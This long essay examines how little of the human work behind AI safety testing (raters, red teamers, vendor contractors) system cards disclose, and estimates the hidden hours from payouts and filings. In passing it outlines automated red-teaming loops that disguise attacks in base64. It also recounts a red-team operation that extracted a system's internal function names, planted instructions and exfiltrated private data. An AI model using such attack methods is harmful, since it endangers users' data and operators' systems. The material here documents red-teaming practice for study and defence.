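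None of the auditors asked how long the labellers worked. They wanted to know whether readers could trust the labels, so they looked for things like training and agreement between labellers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, however, estimated that their own hand-coding of 72 tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €88 per task.

In the 2021 audit, journal articles also reported more of the information that applied to them than conference papers did, on average 53% compared with 31%. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this may be because conference papers are shorter and go through only one round of review. Anthropic's September system card is very long but has only two sentences on crowd workers, so a shortage of space can't be the reason there.

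The best recent evidence on red teaming concerns the instructions given to testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and the rest automated. Some researchers published their full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions. Even full written instructions can omit some of what testers were told, because testers at a live event may ask the organisers questions that the report leaves out.

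Feffer and colleagues tested whether instructions matter by giving 45 versions to a model that generates attacks. Versions with examples tended to produce more successful attacks, and versions that defined the harm tended to produce fewer. People might respond differently, although the researchers had adapted all 45 from instructions written for human testers. They conclude that results published without the instructions are "uninterpretable". That seems too strong for a successful attack, which reveals a weakness regardless of why the tester tried it. It is fairer for a low success rate, since the instructions might have steered testers away from attacks that would have worked.

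### Two early laboratory papers

OpenAI described its contractors in some detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI. It tested applicants on how well they could spot harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Those who passed received training and written instructions, and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

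The workers OpenAI hired wrote example answers and, for about 33,000 requests, ranked between four and nine answers from a model. Any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, to see whether the model's answers would please people other than its trainers. Members of this group agreed with one another 77% of the time.

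*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes in similar detail the crowd workers whom Anthropic told to make its model behave badly. Of the 324 workers, all in the United States, 307 came from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and the Upwork workers $20 an hour. The paper also includes the instructions and a demographic survey that 115 of the workers completed. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so a small minority did most of the work, as was the case among Reddit's moderators.

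An outsider can estimate the hours from these details. Anthropic found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour. The 38,961 attacks it published amount to about 7,800 sets, which would have taken at most 3,900 hours if everyone kept up that pace. An outsider couldn't make the same estimate for the crowd workers in the September 2026 card.

### How Anthropic counted red teamers' hours

Anthropic's more recent papers still report some people's work in detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, here a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 took an active part, but nobody found a universal jailbreak.

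Anthropic estimated how many hours testers had spent by combining its private logs with a survey. For the logs, it divided time into fixed-length blocks and counted every block in which a tester had used the system. For the survey, it paid testers $50 per response and told them that the payment didn't depend on their answer. The combined estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic warns that the true figure may be lower because people can overstate their hours.

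Li and colleagues estimated Reddit moderators' hours with a method much like Anthropic's, but without a survey to correct for time away from the screen. Because Anthropic used such a survey, its estimate partly accounts for unlogged work. By publishing the result, Anthropic also disclosed work that had previously only been logged.

Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, an average of about $20 per estimated hour. Rewards depended on how many questions testers got the model to answer, so someone who spent a week on failed attacks might have earned only the $50 for the survey.

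For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up study, Anthropic asked testers how long each attack had taken them to develop. Their answers could include an evening spent thinking, which a log would not record. Anthropic counted queries only from testers whose requests the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, in case others were using their access for something else.

Anthropic can count testers' hours when it wants to, so the lack of figures in its cards is not simply a technical problem. But a card covers dozens of tests and a whole training process, while each of these papers covers one defence, so estimating hours for every group of workers behind a new model would take far more effort.

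OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also contains much less information about training data than the company's 2022 paper. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. Companies keep this work private, so outsiders can't check whether a finished model behaves as its raters' instructions required.

The human work behind training data can be reported in more detail. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers collected preferences from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The paper includes the instructions, the dates of the work and the range of hourly rates, $28 to $90, which the vendor set according to country and education. The median person completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. The paper describes the vendor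 only as a data labelling platform.

### Timed human baselines

A human baseline shows how well people do on a test that researchers also give to a model. In some studies, the time people take is the result. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person.

For one large set of tasks, METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and offered them bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours long.

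METR used 286 of about 460 attempts. It left out failures, attempts on tasks outside the study, and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Someone who worked all day and failed therefore added nothing to the task's measured length, which may make hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR also recorded the participants' screens and voices to prevent cheating, so it logged far more of their work than appears in the paper.

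*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, relies on 24 human experts. The researchers list some of the organisations where the experts had recently worked, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting, or 96 to 384 hours in total. At least two people attempted each task, but only the best attempt became the expert baseline.

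The hours of human work reported in a paper may be estimates. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators with master's degrees in computer science each checked about 8,800 actions and claims by AI research agents. The paper reports 25 to 50 person-hours for one pass through the material, at 10 to 20 seconds per item. Multiplying the number of items by the time per item gives 24 to 49 hours, so the researchers may have calculated the total from a typical pace without timing the whole job.

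Most benchmark papers report less about the human work. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of tests for language models, found that 146 papers had a human baseline and 305 did not. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests that combine images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, but only one gave a time limit for the people involved. A reader of the other 48 can't tell whether the model beat people who had ten minutes per question or ten seconds.

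### Is labour reported when it is part of the measurement?

One explanation for this pattern is that researchers report labour when it is part of a measurement and omit it when it is only an input. METR couldn't publish the length of a task without saying how long people took. Anthropic needed to report the red teamers' hours because finding no universal jailbreak means little unless readers know how long people searched, and it put "Thousands of Hours of Red Teaming" in the paper's subtitle. The same paper lists preference datasets among the classifiers' training data, but that passage refers to an appendix for details and doesn't mention the people whose preferences they were.

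But the larger audits don't fit this explanation well. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared how well researchers documented three uses of human judgement. Documentation was best for building datasets, which is a kind of supply, and worst for judging a model's output, although those judgements are the measurement. Measuring human performance fell in between. The difference persisted across the years and applied to recruitment and pay as well as quality checks.

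A better explanation may be that researchers describe people when those people's work is the result being reported. In a dataset paper, that work is the product. In METR's study, the researchers set out to measure people's speed. Someone who scores a model's answers is more like a measuring instrument, and readers notice the score without thinking about who gave it. The technicians Shapin describes had a similar position in early English science.

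This would also help explain why the 2026 cards report less of the human work than the 2022 papers did. In its InstructGPT paper, OpenAI wanted to demonstrate the method of learning from contractors' preferences. By 2026 the method was routine. But competition between the laboratories also grew over those years and gave them another reason to say less, so the two causes are hard to separate.

### Reporting standards

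Several groups have proposed what evaluators should disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests, so it applies directly to system cards. Under STREAM, a report that compares a model with people should include the number of participants, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them, as well as their field if it calls them experts. The developer should also describe the conditions of the human test, or explain why there is no human comparison.

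Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend a longer list for labelling and rating. It includes pay, training, the number of people, the number of items and how many people labelled each item, but not hours worked. Feffer and colleagues want researchers to disclose at least 13 features of a red-teaming exercise, including testers' expertise, their incentives and any limit on their time, though a time limit doesn't show how long they worked.

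*Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed existing recommendations for AI evaluation and found that reporting and transparency were the most common themes. But such advice may not change much by itself. In 2022, the main conferences on language processing introduced a checklist that asks researchers about annotation, among other things. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting had already been improving since 2018, and that it improved more slowly after the checklist was introduced. They suggest that the checklist may have formalised what careful researchers were starting to do anyway.

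### Authorship and acknowledgements

Papers can also make workers visible by naming them. In the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI thanked its labellers individually and said the work "would not have been possible" without them. The list has 40 entries, although one name appears twice. OpenAI had already thanked contractors by name in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). At least three people are on both lists, but the lists don't show how long they worked on either project.

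Authorship gives more credit than an acknowledgement. In both audits by Geiger and colleagues, the students who labelled the papers worked for course credit and became co-authors. Many journals now ask for a statement of what each author did, using a standard list of roles. These statements make it clearer how authors divided the work, but they don't cover contractors who aren't authors.

A named contractor can show a future employer the paper, whereas Katya could mention her work for Mercor only in general terms. But some people may not want the credit. Anthropic's crowd workers coaxed a model into offensive and harmful replies, and few would want an employer to find those conversations under their names. Anthropic published how many workers there were and what they were paid without identifying any of them.

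## Does automated testing reduce the human work or hide it?

In 2022, contractors ranked the answers that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, and crowd workers wrote the attacks on Anthropic's early models. Models now do much of this rating and attacking, and they grade many of the results. A system card from 2026 might contain little about human work because there is less of it. If so, the comparison with Reddit would be much weaker, because Reddit's moderators were still doing plenty of work that outsiders couldn't see.

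### When a model does the rating

AI feedback replaces the person who picks the better of two answers. The developer writes a list of principles, for example that an answer should not help anyone plan violence. The model in training produces two answers to a request, and a judging model reads both alongside a principle and picks one. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices, as it would on a person's. In some versions, the model in training also criticises and rewrites its own answer, and the developer trains it to imitate the rewritten one.

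Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. It used a model's choices to make answers less harmful, but still used people's choices to make them more helpful. Human ratings were still in use in 2025, when Google DeepMind listed "human preference" data among the training material for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

People write the principles and check whether they work. If a principle about violence makes the model refuse to discuss kitchen knives, somebody has to notice, reword the principle and run the training again. The judging model may also have learned from earlier human ratings, so a comparison that a contractor made years ago can influence a new model. Reusing the comparison saves work, but it makes the contractor's contribution to a particular model even harder to trace.

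### Automated attacks

Automated red teaming usually runs as a loop:

1. A person sets an objective, such as getting the target model to write a convincing scam.
2. An attacking model writes a request. Software may disguise it, for instance by converting it to base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits.
3. The target model replies.
4. A scoring model judges whether the reply meets the objective.
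5. If it doesn't, the attacking model reads the reply and tries something else, until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that supplies the parts for such attacks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. Microsoft was releasing so many products, with so many new kinds of risk, that testing them entirely by hand had become impractical. The team therefore used PyRIT to move from manual testing to testing "supported by automation".

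On this account, Microsoft automated because it had more to test, and the toolkit let the same people cover more of it. The human hours spent on each product may therefore have fallen without reducing the total. The paper doesn't report hours, so it can't show whether the total fell.

It does give examples of work that people still did. In one operation, the team used requests in less common languages to find the names of a system's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the system write a program to run those functions, and used the program to extract private data. Team members wrote the planted instructions and other prompts by hand, because the attack depended on understanding how the parts of the system fitted together.

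In another test, the team checked an image generator for gender bias. It sent the generator prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" 50 times each, without specifying gender, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Software can send a prompt 50 times in moments, but with ten prompts, somebody would have to look at 500 pictures.

For its Phi-3 language models, Microsoft used "break-fix cycles", in which testers attack a model, developers repair it, and testers attack again. An automated attack is easy to repeat after a repair, but people may still have to look for problems that the repair has created.

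Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that people remain crucial to red teaming. They work on the red team, so they have an interest in saying so, but they also have an interest in promoting their own toolkit. Their evidence is more than two years old, and models have since become much better at planning attacks. Their examples are therefore better evidence of what kinds of work were hard to automate than of how much of that work remains.

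### When a model does the marking

A model grader receives the answer, a set of scoring criteria and sometimes an example of a good answer. Data vendors hire professionals to write some of these criteria. The grader returns a score, often with a short explanation. To check the grader, people score a sample of the same answers and compare the results. If the scores differ too often, they rewrite the criteria or use a different model.

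Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models worked well for simple judgements, such as whether a reply contained hate speech or explicit sexual content. They were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and chemical or biological weapons. In several operations, the team asked specialists to judge material that neither it nor a model could assess. Newer models are probably better at judging material in these fields, but a developer needs specialists to check that too.

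Even an accurate grader can leave people with a lot to read. Suppose a team runs 100,000 automated attacks and 100 of the replies are dangerous. The grader flags 95 of those, along with 1% of the 99,900 safe replies. Of the 1,094 flagged replies, 999 are false alarms. Reading all 1,094 at three minutes each would take a person about 55 hours.

Finding the five dangerous replies that the grader missed is much harder, because they are among nearly 99,000 that it passed. Someone who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 95% chance of finding none. The team could run a second grader over them, or have a specialist look for replies that seem odd. A team that does neither saves time but will have little idea what its grader misses.

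A researcher who reads a flagged transcript and decides that it is harmless may leave no record of that work, or only a changed label in a file. Moderators on Reddit did similar work when they reviewed AutoModerator's removals, but Reddit's log counted each comment they restored.

### The work before an automated test

Somebody also has to decide what to test. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind looked for ways the model might help people cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It used published research and case studies, but also surveys of experts and the judgement of its own specialists. Their estimates of harm helped set priorities. A table of automated results would show the resulting tests, but not the dangers the experts considered and put aside.

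Other tests need people to provide a standard of comparison. Once METR had timed skilled people for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it could reuse their times for each new model. This saves work, but not indefinitely if the models outgrow the tasks. METR found that the length of tasks the best models could complete with 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, after 14 months, people would need four times as long to complete the same number of tasks at the same difficulty for the best models.

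Developers can avoid this cost by estimating how long a task would take a person, as OpenAI did in its recent figures on automated research.

### What share do people still do?

The best recent figures on how much of the work people still do cover AI research and coding in general, not safety testing alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its coding agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, contribute to research. In October 2026, working without human help, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs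 finished models.

These figures support the objection, because the share of work that agents could do alone roughly doubled in seven months. But the remaining 54% of the shorter tasks could include both complete failures and tasks where a person typed one sentence of advice. Readers can't convert such percentages into hours without knowing how long people spent helping.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports earlier OpenAI data showing that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Agents did a lot of coding, evaluation and troubleshooting, but little high-level planning. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

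How automated Google DeepMind's programming appears depends on what the company counts. By September 2026, AI was making 91.3% of the company's code changes, according to an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. But only 11.9% of merge requests, the sets of changes submitted for inclusion in shared code, were "fully autonomous". In the other 88.1%, people still set the direction, corrected the AI or rewrote important parts.

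Neither figure measures human effort, although the first alone might suggest that people had almost stopped programming and the second alone that automation had barely begun. A merge request counted as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so a person could have given instructions twice. At the other extreme, an engineer might have spent all week on one of the 88.1%.

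Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". It found no significant acceleration of research as a whole. In late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's role in improving its successors a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements differ in emphasis, but both are compatible with people still doing a lot of the work, since Kavukcuoglu described AI systems assisting scientists.

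The human work that remains may be checking. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates three-quarters of Google's new code, which human developers then review. The 75 percent figure doesn't include this review work, much as a count of removed comments doesn't include the comments that moderators approved.

Some evidence from science more broadly suggests that people use the time they save to do more work. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they mostly put this time into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output. Many of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI, and the time savings are the scientists' own estimates. Safety testers may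 behave differently, especially contractors, who can lose their project when a model takes over the task.

### How automated counts can mislead readers

Reddit's bots took most of the visible actions and people took most of the invisible ones, so outsiders could credit people with the bots' work or overlook much of what people did. Readers of a system card can make both mistakes. If a developer reports that a model resisted thousands of attacks by "red teamers", some readers will think people made those attacks, when software may have made nearly all of them, and will overestimate how much human ingenuity the model withstood. Other readers will see that the attacks were automated and assume that nobody did much, overlooking the people who chose the targets, wrote the criteria and read the strange results.

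Automated counts are also likely to get more attention because they are large and exact. Journalists can easily quote OpenAI's figure of 700,000 GPU hours for GPT-5.6, but the same paragraph mentions expert humans without giving a comparable figure. Developers can still report both kinds of count. Anthropic reported exact participant numbers for its expert trial of Mythos 5.2 in a card that also contained many automated results.

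Researchers could separate human work from automated work more easily on Reddit than in AI safety testing, because each Reddit log entry named the account responsible. A single safety test result can combine a person's idea, a model's thousand variations on it, an automatic score and a second person's correction. Even a developer with complete records would have trouble classifying that result as human or automated.

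### Less work or less visible work?

Hours are a better measure than shares for deciding between the two. For a given round of testing, the human time is roughly

$$H = S + N \times r \times t$$

The total time people spend is $S + Nrt$, where $S$ is the time spent preparing the tests and checking the grader, $N$ is the number of replies, $r$ is the share that a person reads, and $t$ is the time it takes to read each one. Automation usually reduces $r$ and increases $N$, so the total can rise or fall.

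Before automation, a team that had people read all 1,000 replies in a test, at three minutes each, would spend 50 hours reading. In the earlier example of 100,000 automated attacks, people read only about 1% of the replies but spend 55 hours on them, slightly more than before, not counting any extra preparation. If the grader raised only a tenth as many false alarms, the reading would take about ten hours, and automation would save a great deal of work.

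To show whether automated testing reduces human work or hides it, a developer would have to publish human hours for at least two successive models, covering raters, outside testers and its own staff. If total hours fell, there would be less work, regardless of how much of it the system cards described. If hours stayed level or rose while the cards described less of them, the work would have become less visible. The developer would also need to report how many replies people read and how often they overruled the grader, because hours could also fall if the team simply stopped checking.

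Spending on data vendors would be a poor substitute for a count of hours worked. At the rates recruiters offered lawyers in October 2026, an hour of a lawyer's time costs as much as about 27 hours at the median wage in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. A developer that replaced general raters with a few professionals could spend more while buying far fewer hours.

Automated testing probably does reduce the human work of individual comparisons and simple scoring, because a model can now do in seconds what a rater once did by hand. There is less reason to think it reduces the work of choosing risks, writing criteria and checking graders, which are also among the tasks least likely to be publicly documented. OpenAI's November report has a section on how researchers in general divide their time, and the company could study safety testing in the same way.

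## How large is the gap between the work done and the work reported?

Developers rarely publish the total human hours behind a model, so outsiders have to estimate how much work the system cards leave out. They can get a rough idea of the hours from what vendors pay contractors, but they can't assume that 43% of the work in AI safety testing is invisible just because that is the figure for Reddit.

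### Why the Reddit figure does not transfer

Li and colleagues' 43% is the share of logged actions that were invisible, with both counts taken from the same logs. A system card has no equivalent log, so readers don't know how many ratings and attacks there were and can't work out what share of them the card mentions.

The two fields also record visible work differently. On Reddit, each removed comment leaves its own trace, whereas one sentence about crowd workers in a card could refer to ten people or ten thousand. A grader could reasonably count either all or none of their work as visible because of that sentence.

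Counting actions would be misleading even with a complete log, because some take a minute and others half a day. Suppose contractors make 900 ratings at a minute each and write ten sets of scoring criteria at four hours each. A card that mentions only the ratings covers 99% of the actions but 27% of the hours.

The 43% was also a median, and communities varied so widely that it would be a poor estimate even for another Reddit forum.

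### From payouts to hours

Vendors keep their time records private, but some of them advertise how much they pay out. Dividing that sum by average hourly pay gives the number of paid hours, and multiplying by the share of the work that concerns safety gives

$$H = \frac{365 \times P}{w} \times s$$

Here $P$ is the vendor's payouts per day and $w$ is average hourly pay. The share $s$ covers testing models for safety and giving feedback meant to make them safer.

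Mercor publishes enough to attempt an estimate. In *When you go from $2 million a month*, a May post on the company's engineering blog, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) wrote that Mercor was paying over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors active each week. An undated Mercor job advert puts the payouts at over $3 million a day, and the company's website now puts them at over $4 million. The website figure is probably the most recent, because the site also lists test results for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September.

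The figures for hourly pay are closer together. The same website gives an "average contracted rate" of $90, and elsewhere Mercor advertises an average of more than $95. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, puts the average above $85.

The low column below combines the smallest payouts with the highest pay, and the high column does the reverse.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
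| Payouts per day | $2 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| Average hourly pay | $95 | $90 | $85 |
| Paid hours per year, all work | 7.7 million | 12.2 million | 17.2 million |
| Safety hours if the share is 1% | 77,000 | 122,000 | 172,000 |
| Safety hours if the share is 5% | 384,000 | 608,000 | 859,000 |
| Safety hours if the share is 20% | 1.5 million | 2.4 million | 3.4 million |

The central estimate of 608,000 hours is about what 300 people would work in a year of full-time employment.

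The payout figures look plausible. Sacra reports that payouts make up 60–70% of Mercor's revenue, so payouts of $2 million a day would mean annual revenue of $1 billion to $1.2 billion. Brazeal and Shimozawa write that Mercor had passed an annual rate of $1 billion earlier in 2026. This shows only that the figures are consistent with each other, since Sacra seems to rely partly on the company's own statements.

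The table assumes that Mercor pays the same amount on all 365 days. That fits the blog post, which also gives a weekly total of over $14 million, seven times the daily figure. But Mercor has been growing so quickly that the three columns may mostly reflect different months. Its payouts over the past twelve months were probably well below 365 times the latest daily figure.

### Guessing the safety share

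The three safety shares are guesses, and they cause most of the uncertainty. The highest estimate in the table is about 45 times the lowest. The choice of share accounts for a factor of 20, and payouts and pay together account for little more than a factor of two.

Some evidence suggests the share is small. On its website, Mercor promotes tests of how well models handle legal documents, accounting, engineering, software and banking. The jobs that 科技迷M describes are mostly similar. One aspiring screenwriter had to record himself asking a chatbot for a fitness plan while rattling pots and pans in his kitchen. In another project, teams role-played the staff of an invented mining company and produced a hundred or more emails, meeting notes and forecasts for a model to work with. One worker remembered doing this for 16 hours a day, several days in a row.

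Some projects are harder to classify. Vendors ask contractors for "stumpers", requests that make a model fail. Trying to make a model fail with a request for an inventory dashboard is very like red teaming, except that the failure would only be annoying. Counting stumpers as safety testing could raise the share a great deal. And if "feedback" meant all the ratings, model answers and scoring criteria that shape a model's behaviour, nearly all of Mercor's work for AI developers might qualify.

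The share could also differ between vendors. A vendor that specialised in red teaming might pay out far less than Mercor and still provide more hours of red teaming.

### Why the true number of hours could be higher

Mercor's "average contracted rate" may be too high for this calculation if it averages contracts without accounting for how many hours people work on each. Suppose a lawyer works two hours at $150 an hour and a copywriter works 18 hours at $30. The average of their rates is $90, but together they earn $840 for 20 hours, or $42 an hour. Dividing $840 by $90 would give about nine hours instead of the actual 20.

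The number of contractors provides a partial check. In the middle column, 30,000 people would each average just under eight hours of work a week. That might be right, because many contractors wait weeks for a project and some may have other jobs. But if they averaged 20 hours, they would work 31 million hours a year in total, and payouts of $3 million a day would come to only $35 an hour.

Pay can also drop after people sign up. Katya's third project for Mercor was much like her first, except that she also had to stump the model, and it paid $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker interviewed for the article described tasks that became harder while the time allowed and the pay shrank.

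Bonuses and per-task payments push the estimate in the other direction. They make up some of the money Mercor pays out, so not every $90 pays for an hour of work at the usual rate.

The method also counts only paid hours. If contractors worked one unpaid hour for every four paid ones, the central estimate would rise from 608,000 to 760,000. Most of the extra 152,000 hours would probably be unlogged, since contractors like Chris did unpaid work with the timer off. The 608,000 hours derived from payouts are mostly logged but undisclosed, so it makes sense to report the two figures separately.

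Other vendors are harder to include. According to 科技迷M, Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, but this is a poor guide to how many of them are working. Mercor, for example, advertises over five million experts but reports that about 30,000 of them work in a given week. Sacra puts Mercor's talent pool at over 300,000.

For the industry as a whole, 科技迷M reports only that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to define good work. At $90 an hour, each billion would pay for about 11 million hours.

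### Comparing the estimate with system cards

One of the few figures for human time in the recent cards comes from Anthropic's expert trial of Mythos 5.2, in which 32 people worked a total of at most 512 hours. The central estimate for Mercor is about 1,200 times that total. Even the lowest estimate for Mercor is 16 times the 4,720 hours that Anthropic reported in a research paper for attacks on its classifiers.

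These ratios do not measure the gap for any one card. Mercor's hours cover a year of work for many clients, while the 512 hours concern a single model. The people in the trial may not have worked through Mercor, in which case the estimate excludes their hours.

Dividing the hours among clients and models helps a little, but it takes more guesswork. Brazeal and Shimozawa write that six of the "Mag 7", seven of the largest American technology companies, trust Mercor. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not among the seven, have also been clients. If these eight companies each released five models a year and bought equal amounts of safety work, the total would cover 40 models:

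| | Lowest estimate | Central estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety hours per model | 1,900 | 15,200 | 86,000 |
| Compared with 512 hours | 4 times | 30 times | 170 times |

But equal shares are very unlikely. One developer may have bought most of the safety work and another none, and a developer may have used several vendors for the same model. The figure for any one card could therefore be as low as zero.

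The estimate is more informative about the industry. Contractors at a single vendor probably do many times more safety work in a year than the main developers' cards report in hours, unless the safety share is far below 1%.

### What Anthropic's stock-market filing adds

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, provides another way to look at the money. The company had to describe its finances in the filing before it sold shares to the public.

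The filing puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That figure presumably excludes people who work for its vendors. Mercor alone has almost six times as many active contractors each week, although they work across all of Mercor's clients.

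The headcount also gives a rough estimate of staff hours. If 5% of the 5,300 worked full time on safety testing, that would come to about 530,000 hours a year, nearly as much as the central estimate for all of Mercor's clients together. The 5% is another guess, but the result suggests that a developer's own staff could account for a large part of the unreported work.

Dividing Anthropic's personnel spending by an hourly wage would not give a better estimate of the hours worked, because much of that spending was pay in shares. The company spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, and its pay in shares rose by $1.9 billion in a year.

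Spending on human data is harder to find. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives first-half revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so operating expenses came to about $17 billion. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, lists the largest categories:

| First half of 2026 | Billion dollars |
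|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | 8.95 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.17 |
| Personnel | 3.15 |
| Everything else, by subtraction | 1.7 |

Neither Franzen nor EconoTimes gives a figure for contractors or human data. The filing may break the costs down further, since it runs to more than 400 pages (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

The remaining $1.7 billion could include payments to data vendors, along with everything else a large company buys. But Anthropic might also count some of those payments under another heading, so the $1.7 billion isn't a firm upper limit. It would also be far too high as an estimate. If Anthropic had spent all of it on vendors that passed on 60–70% to their contractors, the money would have paid for 11 to 13 million hours at $90, about twice what all of Mercor's clients together would buy in half a year, using the middle column.

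Spending that looks minor in a company's accounts could still involve a lot of people. One per cent of Anthropic's operating expenses in those six months was $170 million. If vendors passed on 65% of that to workers, it would pay for about 1.2 million hours, or about 1,200 people working full time for half a year. Investors might not need a separate line for an expense of that size.

Franzen notes that some of Anthropic's agreements with outside model evaluators expose the company to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims. This information is useful to shareholders, but it doesn't help estimate how long the evaluators worked.

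### Incomplete reporting and intent

A large gap would show that system cards are an incomplete record of the human work, but not that developers meant to mislead anyone. The gap would be the same size whether a developer had hidden the missing hours, never asked for them or considered them irrelevant. Reddit doesn't mark comments that moderators have approved, and few people would take that as an attempt to deceive readers.

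Poor records are one innocent explanation. Brazeal and Shimozawa admit that Mercor kept some important data outside its main system. Project leads recorded contractors' bonuses for completed tasks in a spreadsheet and paid them by hand, so they sometimes forgot a bonus or mistyped the amount. Accountants had to compare several sets of records before each round of invoices. A developer that asked for the hours behind one model might have received an unreliable answer, or one that took weeks to prepare.

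This explanation may not hold much longer. Mercor is building a permanent ledger that records each payment once and never changes an entry, and it wants every tool to use the same definition of a finished task. The company's reasons are financial, but the same records would make hours easier to report.

Showing intent would require evidence of what the developer knew and why it left the hours out. An internal message would be strong evidence if it showed that staff had the total and removed it to make a test look more thorough. A card that described extensive human testing would also be strong evidence if the logs showed only an afternoon's work, although the gap in hours would then be tiny because testers had done so little work that the card could have left out.

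### A study that could measure the gap

Researchers could measure the gap by comparing private logs from a sample of projects with the public documents about the models those projects served. At least one vendor and one of its clients would have to take part, because the vendor knows the hours worked and the client knows which models the work was used for.

The vendor would list every project it ran for that client in a year, including cancelled ones like Katya's first project. The researchers would then choose from the list, because the companies might offer their best-documented projects if they made the choice.

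Projects also vary widely in size. Sacra reports that a single one can involve more than 5,000 contractors, and the people working on it may not know how many colleagues they have. Members of a team called "Management Consulting World No. 133" could only guess from its name that hundreds or thousands of others were doing the same job. Because sizes vary so much, the researchers should include all of the largest projects and draw the rest at random. If half of 100 randomly drawn projects were missing from the public documents, the true proportion missing among the smaller projects would probably lie between 40% and 60%.

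For each project, the vendor would supply the total hours from its time tracker, the hours it paid for, and the number of finished tasks, with no names or screenshots. The researchers would need both sets of hours, because a reviewer can remove time that a contractor has recorded. They would also have to collect any spreadsheets that project leads kept separately. The client would say which models each project had contributed to. Where a project contributed to several models, the researchers could divide its hours equally between them, then repeat the calculation with a different rule to see how much the answer changed.

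Two people would next read the system cards and research papers and grade how each project appears in them. They shouldn't know the hours while grading, in case they search harder for traces of the big projects. They would also need more than one definition of disclosure, as an invented example with three projects shows:

| Project | Logged hours | What the public documents contain |
|---|---|---|
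| Rating answers for safety | 10,000 | A general sentence about contractors |
| Attacking the model | 2,000 | The number of hours |
| Rating project, later cancelled | 500 | Nothing |

If work counts as disclosed only when the developer states the hours, the gap is 10,500 of 12,500 hours, or 84%. If a general sentence about the work also counts as disclosure, the gap falls to 500 hours, or 4%. Researchers who published only one percentage could make the developer look secretive or open, depending on which they chose.

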